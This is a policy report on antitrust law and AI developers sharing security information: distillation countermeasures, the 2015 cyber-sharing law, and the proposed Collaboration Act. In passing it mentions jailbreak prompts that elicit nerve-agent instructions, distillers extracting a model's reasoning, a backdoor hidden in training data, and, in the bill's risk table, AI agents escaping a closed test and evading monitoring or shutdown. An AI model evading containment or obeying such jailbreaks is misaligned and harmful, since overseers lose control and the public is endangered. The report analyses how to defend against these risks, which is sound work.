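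Developers already use countermeasures individually. Google says it has defences that can make a student model perform worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique distillers had used to extract Claude's reasoning.

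Explaining one of these techniques to a rival seems much like explaining how to block a jailbreak, and probably carries little more legal risk. Agreeing to adopt the same usage limits or identity checks is riskier, because these are part of what each company offers its customers. If the Forum's members have avoided discussing countermeasures altogether, they have probably been more cautious than the law requires.

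### Who benefits from stopping distillation?

American developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation of their models. Chinese models are usually cheaper, and many are free to download. Hindustan Times cites an anonymous source who said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The public, however, might prefer the cheaper models.

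Google's own report supports some of this scepticism. It says that distillation does not typically put average users at risk and mainly threatens companies that develop models or sell access to them. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon threatens the public directly, whereas a distilled model does so only if it has a dangerous ability and weaker safeguards than the original.

Developers share a commercial interest in preventing distillation, which makes it a promising subject for cooperation. That interest also gives courts a reason to examine the cooperation more closely, because the "attacker" is a competitor and the defence could keep that competitor's products off the market.

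The Forum's members don't all want the same policy. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* reports that Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI later backed the letter, according to TechRadar. A company can support open-weight models and still object to distillation, but these members would probably resist a campaign against Chinese models in general.

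### How much does distillation matter?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests reflects a company's effort and is weak evidence of how much its models improved.

Toner accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they do, and describes their scientists as genuinely innovative. Hindustan Times noted in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Anthropic said only that that progress depends on American models "in significant part". It also used that claim to defend US limits on chip exports, which it has long supported.

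A small collection of excellent answers can matter much more at the end of training, when a model learns to reason through problems or use tools. Developers use most of a training set earlier, to teach general abilities. The three companies could therefore have benefited from the 16 million exchanges even if these made up a small share of their training data. If each exchange produced 1,000 words, a figure assumed for illustration, the companies would have collected 16 billion words. That is about 0.5% of a training set of three trillion words, and the leading models train on sets of roughly that size or larger.

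Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would affect this last stage soonest, and therefore the updates between major releases. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, even a perfect defence against distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

The next year may provide better evidence, but it will be hard to interpret because American companies have strengthened their defences at about the same time as the US government has restricted Chinese access to chips. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. If Chinese progress slows, outsiders will struggle to tell how much is due to a lack of American models' outputs and how much to a lack of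 computing power.

### What governments have done

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises, according to The Straits Times.

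Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the list over distillation. China had warned in September that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

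Legislation has moved slowly too. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of American AI models.

The September advisory may be the government's most useful contribution to information sharing so far. It gives every provider names and methods, including providers outside the Forum, and no company needed an agreement with a rival to receive it. The agencies also recommended that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare activity across their platforms, but they had no power to promise that antitrust enforcers would approve.

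The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department chip rule that took effect on November 19. It covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA reports that some operators need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both this rule and American companies' own defences.

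Sanctions and export rules bind every American provider without requiring rivals to agree, so they avoid the antitrust problem. But they are slow and public, and a distiller can change its accounts in a day. To allow faster cooperation, Toner asked the Justice Department in April to state that companies may coordinate their defences against distillation, but the department has not publicly done so.

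## What did the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats achieve?

Congress has already exempted one kind of security sharing from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that warn each other or the government about attacks on computer systems, and the proposed Collaboration Act takes a similar approach. Business groups want to keep these protections, but there is little evidence of how much they increase sharing. Participation in the government's sharing programme fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, although the protections stayed the same.

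### What the Act protects

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, which the U.S. Code now defines in section 650 of title 6. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes an attack or a weakness, such as the internet address attackers connect from or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure, such as a filter that blocks the attackers' address, detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act protects it only if it serves a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a computer system or the information on it.

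The antitrust exemption, as Just Security quotes it, provides that "it shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" for companies to exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes. They may also help each other prevent or investigate an attack. Unlike the agencies' 2014 statement, the Act also protects a company against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. The exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up markets, organise a boycott, or exchange customer lists or competitive plans.

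Courts must also promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows. This protection does not cover claims over the attack itself, so customers whose data was stolen can still sue the company over poor security.

Companies that share with the government get further protection. Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the information through a public records request. Regulators cannot use it to punish a company for lawful activities, though they may consider it when writing cybersecurity rules. In return, a company must check each indicator before sharing it and remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

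### Where the protection stops for AI

Suppose attackers steal an engineer's password at developer A and use it to log in to the servers that hold A's newest model. A wants to send developer B the addresses the attackers used and a rule for spotting similar logins. The attackers entered a computer system without permission, the addresses are a cyber threat indicator, and the rule is a defensive measure. The Act therefore probably covers sharing both, as long as A leaves out the engineer's name, which B doesn't need.

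Suppose a paying customer finds a series of prompts that gets A's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The Act probably doesn't cover A if it sends those prompts to B. As with the 2014 statement, the difficulty is that the customer has not broken into anything. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat by its possible harm to a computer system or the information on it, while the likely victims of a nerve agent are people. A lawyer could argue that the model's safeguards are a security control and that the prompts are a method of defeating it, but the Act covers only security controls that protect systems and information.

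Sending them would probably still be legal under ordinary antitrust law, but A would lack the Act's guarantee.

It is less clear whether the Act covers sharing prompts that make a model write attack code. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat includes actions that may result in an unauthorised effort against a computer system, and someone could use the code for that. A developer that shares such prompts with another developer therefore has a reasonable argument that the Act protects it. The argument is much weaker if the developer wants to warn that a new model is dangerously good at biology, because there is no attack to describe.

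It is also doubtful whether the Act covers distillation. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, and breaking the terms may be the clearest thing a distiller has done wrong. The developer has a stronger case that the Act applies if the distiller used fraudulent accounts, and a contract with a business customer may not count as consumer terms. This uncertainty may explain the legal caution that Toner described to the Senate.

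### The government's sharing programme

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create a way for companies to send it threat information. The department set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that has passed threat indicators between participants' computers since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the programme's figures.

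| Year | Participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

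Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell by 56% and the number of indicators by 93%. Most of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency, which had shared about nine million before it stopped in 2022. The total fell by about nine million that year. The Record reports that the agency left because of unspecified security concerns.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants on the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, among other factors. The lack of a strategy explains slow growth better than it explains the loss of half the participants in one year. Federal participation fell as steeply as private participation, from 52 agencies and other federal bodies in 2020 to 21 in 2021.

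The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the programme's public collection and 83% of those in its federal collection, more than four million in each. Without it, the total for 2024 would have been below 2.3 million.

The totals are also a poor measure of the information's quality. An address that attackers abandoned last week counts as much as a warning that stops a break-in. In an earlier review, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the programme grew in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress in improving the overall quality of its information.

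For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all of them private organisations, and those interviewed said the service was useful. Ten replies from current users are weak evidence for the value of a programme that costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

### Sharing outside the programme

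The fall in the programme's numbers doesn't mean that American companies shared less overall, because the Act also protects companies that share with each other directly or through an ISAC, and they don't have to tell the government how much they share that way. A bank that left the automated programme in 2021 but kept sending the same indicators to its industry's ISAC would appear in the inspector general's figures only as a departure.

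Federal agencies have other channels too. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists FBI alerts, an energy programme that collects indicators at the edges of companies' networks, and a Treasury feed for banks that started in May 2024. The Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use the automated programme to receive indicators, though both are among the seven agencies responsible for carrying out the Act.

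The same report concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, and found no known harm to anyone's privacy. The privacy finding is reassuring, given that the Act lets companies pass information about attacks to intelligence agencies. But the inspectors mostly checked whether agencies had followed the law, and did not measure whether companies stopped more attacks.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by Congress's audit agency, says that policies and actions under the Act have "positively contributed" to sharing, and that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before it. But the ISACs are older than the Act, and the Justice Department cleared an electric power group to share security information in 2000. GAO may have meant automated sharing with the government, which was new.

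To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to know what companies would have shared without it. The Act gave every American company the same protection on the same day, so there is no obvious comparison group. Other changes around that time would have encouraged sharing. The antitrust agencies had published their reassuring statement 20 months earlier, and the automated service opened within about a year of the Act.

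According to an article in Just Security, the Act's protections may have done little to change what antitrust law allows, but they "dramatically improved clarity and certainty". This is plausible, since lawyers can approve an exchange faster when a statute names it. However, the article doesn't count the exchanges that lawyers approved because of the Act.

### Lapses and short renewals

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, as Congress had written it to, and stayed out of force during the government shutdown until a stopgap funding law revived it. MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that Congress had left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill, so the Act was due to expire again on January 30, 2026. It briefly lapsed again before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026.

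The latest extension is part of a stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 3, 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). It keeps the Act in force until December 11.

Few members of Congress appear to oppose the Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that efforts to renew it are otherwise bipartisan, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the renewal to address his concerns about free speech, has blocked them. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that extension in the bill.

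The House provision would add a definition of AI to the Act and deal with AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. MeriTalk describes this as AI used to defend computer systems, so the provision would probably not help a developer that wants to share the nerve agent prompts.

On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Thune said the text could appear that weekend. Senators were still negotiating over the defence bill, mainly because some Democrats wanted it to cut off money for the war with Iran. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but is due to expire in about a week, and its renewal may depend on a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity.

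After the Act expires, it still protects earlier sharing, but new exchanges lose the antitrust exemption and the protection from lawsuits. Companies then have to rely on the 2014 statement and ordinary antitrust law, as AI developers do when they share jailbreaks.

It is not clear whether companies shared less during the two lapses. Before the first, officials told the DHS inspector general that they had no immediate plan to close the automated service if the Act expired, but that its volume would probably fall. The inspectors' figures end in 2024, so they don't show whether the volume fell.

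Even a weekly count would be difficult to interpret. One platform supplied most of the indicators in 2024, so a decision by that company could outweigh everyone else's. Companies that expected Congress to renew the Act within weeks also had little reason to end their sharing arrangements, so losing the Act permanently could have a much larger effect than a short lapse.

In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, several industry associations warned that another lapse in the law would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk". Gold Eagle is the Treasury's new clearinghouse, through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws in response to AI-assisted attacks. The associations said the administration shared their view. Their warning may be right, but their members would keep their legal protection if Congress extended the law.

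### What the record can predict about AI developers

The automated programme had 304 participants in 2020 but only 88 in 2023. Companies had the same antitrust exemption in both years, so the exemption cannot explain the fall and was not enough to prevent it. A similar exemption for AI would probably remove one legal objection to sharing information, but not the commercial reasons for withholding it.

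An exemption could still be useful. Participation in the automated programme might have fallen further without the Act, and direct exchanges between companies may have grown. The strongest case for an exemption is that it would allow conversations that lawyers currently stop, and the programme's figures don't cover those.

The programme is also a poor guide to how a small group behaves. It broadcast information to about a hundred organisations, many of which had no relationship with each other, and a company could receive millions of indicators without contributing any. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, who can probably at least see if one of them never contributes.

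A small group depends even more on its largest contributor. If one member of the Forum supplies most of the useful jailbreak reports and then leaves, only five companies remain to replace them. The automated programme's volume recovered in 2024 because a large new contributor joined, but very few companies could make up for such a loss among frontier developers.

The kind of information also matters. Computers can apply a list of hostile addresses automatically, but engineers have to work through each jailbreak report. Ten good reports a year could be more useful to a developer than ten million addresses.

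The Act's record does not show whether companies would abuse an antitrust exemption. Congress told the inspectors general to review privacy, classification, timeliness and barriers to sharing, but not competition. If companies had used security meetings to discuss prices, the inspectors general's reports would probably not have revealed it.

The Act has lapsed more than once, and the September 2026 extension renewed it for only ten weeks. Few companies would design a new sharing system around a protection that might expire that soon. Frontier developers would face the same problem if Congress gave an AI exemption an expiry date and then let unrelated disputes hold up its renewal.

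## What would the proposed Collaboration Act change?

The proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Collaboration Act) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information about serious AI risks, and they could agree to delay or limit a model because of such a risk. Exchanging warnings is probably legal already in most cases, so companies would mainly gain certainty. Agreeing to delay a model carries a serious risk of breaking the law today, so the bill would change much more there. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Congress has passed the bill.

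Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led the House version, H.R. 9914. The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation, but it covers much more.

### Which risks would count?

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six "covered" security risks. Each is something that could happen with AI, so companies would not have to wait for an attack to discuss it. The examples in the table do not come from the bill.

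| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| A covered nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Hackers working for a foreign government copy a model's weights |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbroken model explains how to make a nerve agent |
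| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on national public health or safety | An agent shuts down the pumps of a large water utility |
| AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, contain or switch it off | Agents escape from a closed test, as OpenAI's did in July |
| AI improves AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of any of the above | A model trains a more dangerous successor without human review |
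| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a covered nation | Someone hides a backdoor in a model's training data |

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Just Security.

This list suits AI developers much better than the 2015 Act does. The weapons risk covers the nerve agent prompts, even though the customer who found them did not break into any system. It also covers a warning that a new model is dangerously good at biology.

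Some jailbreaks that can do serious harm match none of the six risks, such as those that make a model produce sexual images of children or write convincing scam letters. Words such as "substantially" also leave room for argument. If a model only repeats what a chemistry textbook says about nerve agents, a court might decide that it doesn't substantially help anyone make one. A developer that shared the prompts behind such answers to find out how much they help would still have a good case, because the bill protects evaluating and testing a risk as well as preventing it.

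### What could companies do together?

The first exemption would let two or more organisations outside the federal government exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another an engineer for a week to help test a safeguard. They would not need a written contract or the government's permission.

The second exemption lets companies coordinate, or sign an agreement, to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the training, testing or release of AI. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that states the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The restriction can begin as soon as they have sent the notice, because the bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval. The bill also sets no maximum length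 for a delay.

The sponsors' summaries don't always match the bill's text. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release from the same office, says the second exemption covers "high-risk AI models", but the bill doesn't limit it to those models.

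*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, says the legislation "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. A more important difference is that, in the bill's text, this list limits only the first exemption. The drafters probably chose not to apply it to joint delays, because an agreement to keep products off the market can look like several of the listed offences. A plain agreement on prices would still be illegal, since it does not reduce a risk by delaying or limiting AI.

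### What would they have to prove?

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The Act would still count a purpose as exclusive if an "insubstantial part" of the action served other purposes. An engineer who sends ten pages of attack prompts and adds a line asking whether the other company is hiring would probably be protected, but a two-hour meeting with half the time spent on product plans would not.

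Banks's office calls the exemption a "safe harbor", but "affirmative defence", the term used in Schiff's one-page summary, is more accurate. The exemption would not stop anyone from filing a suit. Good faith and purpose are questions of fact, so a judge may not be able to settle them until both sides have gone through the company's emails, which is expensive.

The defence could still change a lawyer's advice. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a suit costing $600 million gave an expected cost of $600,000. Suppose, again with invented figures, that under the bill the company would win nine out of ten such suits and spend $5 million defending each one. The expected cost would fall to about $65,000 (0.001 × ($5 million + 0.1 × $600 million)). It could fall further if plaintiffs who expect to lose decide not to sue.

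A company that receives information would have to use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, it might store reports in a restricted folder, log who opens them, and keep them away from its sales staff. A recipient that broke these rules would lose its protection, but the sender would apparently keep its own. Forum members already limit themselves to nine permitted uses, so they would probably need to add little.

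The act would require the government to keep notices of joint delays confidential, even from public records requests, and to use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the delay. Read literally, the limit on use would prevent the antitrust division from telling CAISI's testers that a notice describes a model with dangerous biological abilities. The companies could tell CAISI themselves, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

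The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence. Even if they acted in good faith, the Attorney General could seek one by showing that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, if several developers held back a model that is very good at finding software flaws, this might weaken hospitals' security more than it hindered criminals.

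### A start-up reports a jailbreak

Suppose a ten-person start-up rents a model from developer A and finds prompts that make the model give detailed advice on building a chemical weapon. The start-up wants to send the prompts to A and to developer B, whose model may have the same flaw.

The first exemption would cover both messages if the advice was good enough to count as substantial help, or if the start-up was sending the prompts to find out whether it was. The start-up's exemption would not depend on whether A or B had proper internal controls. But if B replied with a filter that blocks the prompts, the start-up would also become a recipient and would need its own controls. A restricted folder and a written rule might be enough for a ten-person company, but the bill does not define "reasonable".

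The start-up already faces little antitrust risk and may not even compete with A. The bill would mainly save the start-up's lawyer time, because the lawyer could check the message against a list in the statute instead of analysing the market.

A's terms of use might cause more trouble. If they forbid attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, A could close the start-up's account or sue it for breach of contract, and the bill would provide no defence. A would be foolish to do so, but a start-up whose whole product runs on A's model might not want to take the risk.

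### Three companies block a Chinese distiller

Suppose three developers suspect that a Chinese company is distilling their models, and compare what they know about the accounts involved. Just Security quotes a list of useful signs from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

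The first exemption probably covers this exchange, but less clearly than the sponsors have suggested. The first covered risk must involve a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are commercial companies, and the bill doesn't specify how much Chinese government influence counts as control. The developers could argue that they were investigating who was behind the accounts, which is a protected purpose. They could also rely on the sixth risk, which expressly includes "systematic querying" designed to copy a model's capabilities. That risk covers distillers of any nationality if the copy would create a substantial danger, such as by helping with weapons.

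The first exemption does not allow exchanges of price or cost information, so the developers could compare the timing of payments but not what their ordinary customers pay.

The companies then agree that none of them will serve the suspicious accounts. Under section 3(d) of the bill, the first exemption does not permit "boycotting", and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a boycott in the usual antitrust sense. The bill could therefore exempt the companies' exchange of information but not their agreement to act on it.

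The second exemption might protect the agreement. It covers agreements that reduce a covered risk by limiting the "use" of AI, and closing a distiller's accounts limits its use of the models. The ban on boycotting doesn't apply to this exemption. But a court could decide that "limiting the use" only covers restricting a model for everyone, such as by capping requests, and doesn't cover cutting off one company. Courts usually interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly. The developers would also have to prove that shutting out a competitor was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose, which would be difficult if cheap Chinese models were taking sales from them.

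The companies could avoid having a boycott agreement to defend by deciding separately which accounts to close. They would need the second exemption only if they wanted a binding commitment, such as a common blacklist that all three must apply within an hour.

Even then, the notice requirement is poorly suited to dealing with a distiller that can change its accounts in a day. The developers could try to cover a standing rule with one notice that describes the kinds of accounts they will block, but it is unclear whether that would be specific enough.

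### The distiller is American

If the accounts belong to a company in Ohio that wants to build a cheaper coding assistant, the first covered risk doesn't apply, because no covered nation is involved. The sixth applies only if the copy would create a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. An assistant that only repairs websites wouldn't create such a risk, though it might if it could also break into banks.

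The exemption would therefore probably not cover joint action against the company in Ohio. Developers could still lawfully warn each other if doing so passed the ordinary antitrust tests. But they would be acting together against a domestic competitor without the bill's protection, and a court would have good reason to examine that closely.

Developers often don't know at first who is behind a campaign. If they honestly suspected China when they started comparing records, their early exchanges would probably qualify as an investigation of a covered risk. If they later learned that the accounts belonged to an ordinary American start-up, they could no longer rely on that suspicion, so a careful company would record what it believed and when.

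If an American reseller passes on requests for a Chinese developer, the reseller's nationality would not matter, because the sixth risk includes access "for the benefit of" a covered nation or an entity it controls. The developers would still have to show that the Chinese customer was under government control or that the copy would be dangerous.

### Two companies wait for government testing

Just Security gives an example of when companies might want to coordinate. An executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a new frontier model's release, and the government had reportedly considered 90 days. A company that alone offered 90 days would give its competitors two extra months to win customers. If two competitors both agreed to wait 90 days, neither would lose ground to the other.

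This agreement fits the second exemption well. A and B could discuss the plan, send their notice, and begin to wait. The notice would have to name a specific danger, such as help with cyber weapons. "More time for testing" would probably be too vague.

The developers would find it hardest to prove their purpose. Suppose A could not have launched on time anyway because its new data centre will not be ready for two months. An email saying so would help a plaintiff argue that A made the agreement so that the other developer would be delayed too. The agreement also would not restrain a third developer, which could release its model during the 90 days and take customers from both.

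The bill would change this case more than any of the others. Without it, A and B's agreement risks being held illegal per se, but under the bill they could win by proving that the agreement had a genuine safety purpose, even if customers had to wait longer or pay more.

Several companies could also use the second exemption to release a new model only to trusted partners at first. Just Security argues that this would delay distillation, but only if all companies with comparable models did it, since a distiller needs access to just one. It cites Meserole's testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The shrinking lead explains why the sponsors wanted to protect limits on models as well as warnings, though these figures don't show how much time a joint restriction would regain.

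### Companies share data on ordinary fraud

AI companies also lose money to people who pay with stolen cards or open hundreds of accounts to collect free trials. Using a model this way is unauthorised, but it doesn't normally help make a weapon or benefit a covered nation, so the bill would not protect companies that pool records of it. Ordinary antitrust law may well allow them to pool these records anyway.

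Fraud and distillation can look the same. Suppose two developers want to exchange 1,000 suspicious accounts each week, of which 940 probably belong to card thieves and 60 may be distilling a model for China. If they exchanged the whole list for both purposes, they could hardly claim that fighting ordinary fraud was an insubstantial part of the exchange. They would do better to keep two lists, with separate rules and perhaps separate staff. Some accounts would end up on the wrong list, but the companies should not lose their defence over honest mistakes.

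### What would smaller developers gain?

The exemption does not depend on a company's size or membership in any group. Two start-ups could use it to warn each other without involving the Forum or any large developer. According to Schiff's press release, the exemption covers work through the Forum, CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center and other consortia. The bill's text does not name any of these bodies, so an exchange through the Forum would have to meet the same conditions as an email between two start-ups.

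Smaller developers would probably gain more legal certainty than the Forum's members, who already have a signed agreement.

Businesses that do not develop AI could use the exemption too. For example, a hospital could tell three AI developers that an AI agent had interfered with its systems, and the developers could share what they know about the cause. Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share threat information, has endorsed the bill.

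Small companies would be less able to afford to use the exemption in court. A start-up would have to prove its good faith to the same standard as Google, and $5 million in legal fees would bankrupt many start-ups even if they won. Start-ups would probably rely on the bill more to discourage lawsuits than to win them.

Large developers might still not reply. The bill would remove one reason for a Forum member to refuse a start-up, but the member would still worry about leaks and expect little in return. Even an expected legal cost of $65,000 is more than a company pays for staying silent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in Schiff's press release that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Losing it may shame some of them into sharing, but outsiders would struggle to tell which companies had stayed silent.

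### What would stay the same?

The bill would not require developers to share information, so a developer could find a jailbreak that works on every leading model and tell nobody. Reporting duties are a separate approach. The bill also would not give any company a right to join the Forum or to receive what its members tell each other.

The Collaboration Act doesn't create an exchange either. A separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The roundtable would write guidance but would not necessarily pass urgent warnings between companies. NIST would also work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for stopping them. Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a cosponsor of the Collaboration Act, introduced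 that bill on October 22.

The Collaboration Act protects companies only from antitrust claims. Holland & Knight lists other legal risks for companies that want to slow development together, including trade secrets, export controls, state AI laws and duties to shareholders. Several of these would also affect ordinary sharing:

- A customer could sue A for breach of contract if A had promised to keep the customer's data confidential and then sent its prompts to B.
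- A user could bring a privacy claim if the shared records included personal conversations.
- Someone injured with a jailbroken model's help could use A's written warning as evidence that A knew about the flaw.
- The government could penalise A for sending controlled technical information to a foreign developer without a licence.

The same limits apply to SAFE, the proposed exchange for reports of accidents with AI agents. The bill could protect SAFE's members from antitrust suits over reports that concern a covered risk. But members are probably more worried about being sued by a company whose server their agent broke into, and the bill would not prevent that.

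American law also cannot exempt anyone from European competition law. Even if American law allowed A and B to agree to delay a model, the European Commission could still investigate them.

The bill's supporters often compare it with the 2015 Act, and it takes the same basic approach. The bill's antitrust exemption is wider than the 2015 Act's, but it offers less protection from other claims.

| | The 2015 Act | The Collaboration Act as introduced |
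|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to computer systems and the information on them | Six AI risks, including help with weapons and loss of control |
| Protected exchanges | Threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Any information or assistance about a covered risk |
| Joint delays and limits | Not covered | Covered, after written notice |
| Required purpose | Cybersecurity | "Exclusively" a covered security purpose, with a small allowance for others |
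| Other lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss those that meet the Act's conditions | No protection |
| Information given to the government | Exempt from public records requests, with limits on use by regulators | The same exemption only for notices of delays and limits |
| Personal information | Companies must remove what they know is unrelated to the threat | No rule |
| Government exchange | An automated service run by CISA | None |
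| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | No expiry date |

Meserole asked for clearer disclosure rules, but the bill would provide them only for notices of delays. A jailbreak report that a developer sends to CAISI would get no new protection from public records requests.

The bill has no expiry date, so it would spare companies the short renewals that have made the 2015 Act unreliable. But it takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act. If that Act expired, a plaintiff might argue that the definitions had expired too. A court would probably reject the argument, but Congress could prevent it by copying the definitions into the bill.

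### How far has it got?

Latta proposed an earlier version on June 18, 2026, as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Lawmakers attach unrelated proposals to defence bills because Congress passes one every year. It is unclear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gave companies less protection than the July bill. It covered sharing information to coordinate a delay, but did not mention agreements to carry one out. A and B might therefore have had protection while they discussed a 90-day wait, but much less once they agreed to it. Companies also had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and would lose the exemption if either decided the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

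Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on July 13. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires notice to the Attorney General alone, but still refers only to exchanges for coordinating a delay. The Senate did not vote on the amendment that day. MeriTalk reports that a motion to start debating the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on July 14, with Democrats objecting to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost.

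The separate bills followed nine days later, with three changes that favoured the companies. They added explicit protection for agreements, named distillation in the first covered risk, and required the government to make its case in court before it could stop a delay that companies had properly justified. Seven more House members, five Republicans and two Democrats, cosponsored the House bill. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers in the sponsors' press releases, though the others don't necessarily oppose the legislation.

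*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, though "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption did not last. By then, PYMNTS was also reporting resistance to antitrust waivers more generally, partly over whether they would strengthen the largest companies.

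The defence bill remains the quickest route to enacting the antitrust exemption. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three chip export bills for the final package and could publish the package within days. There is no public confirmation that negotiators have included or rejected the exemption.

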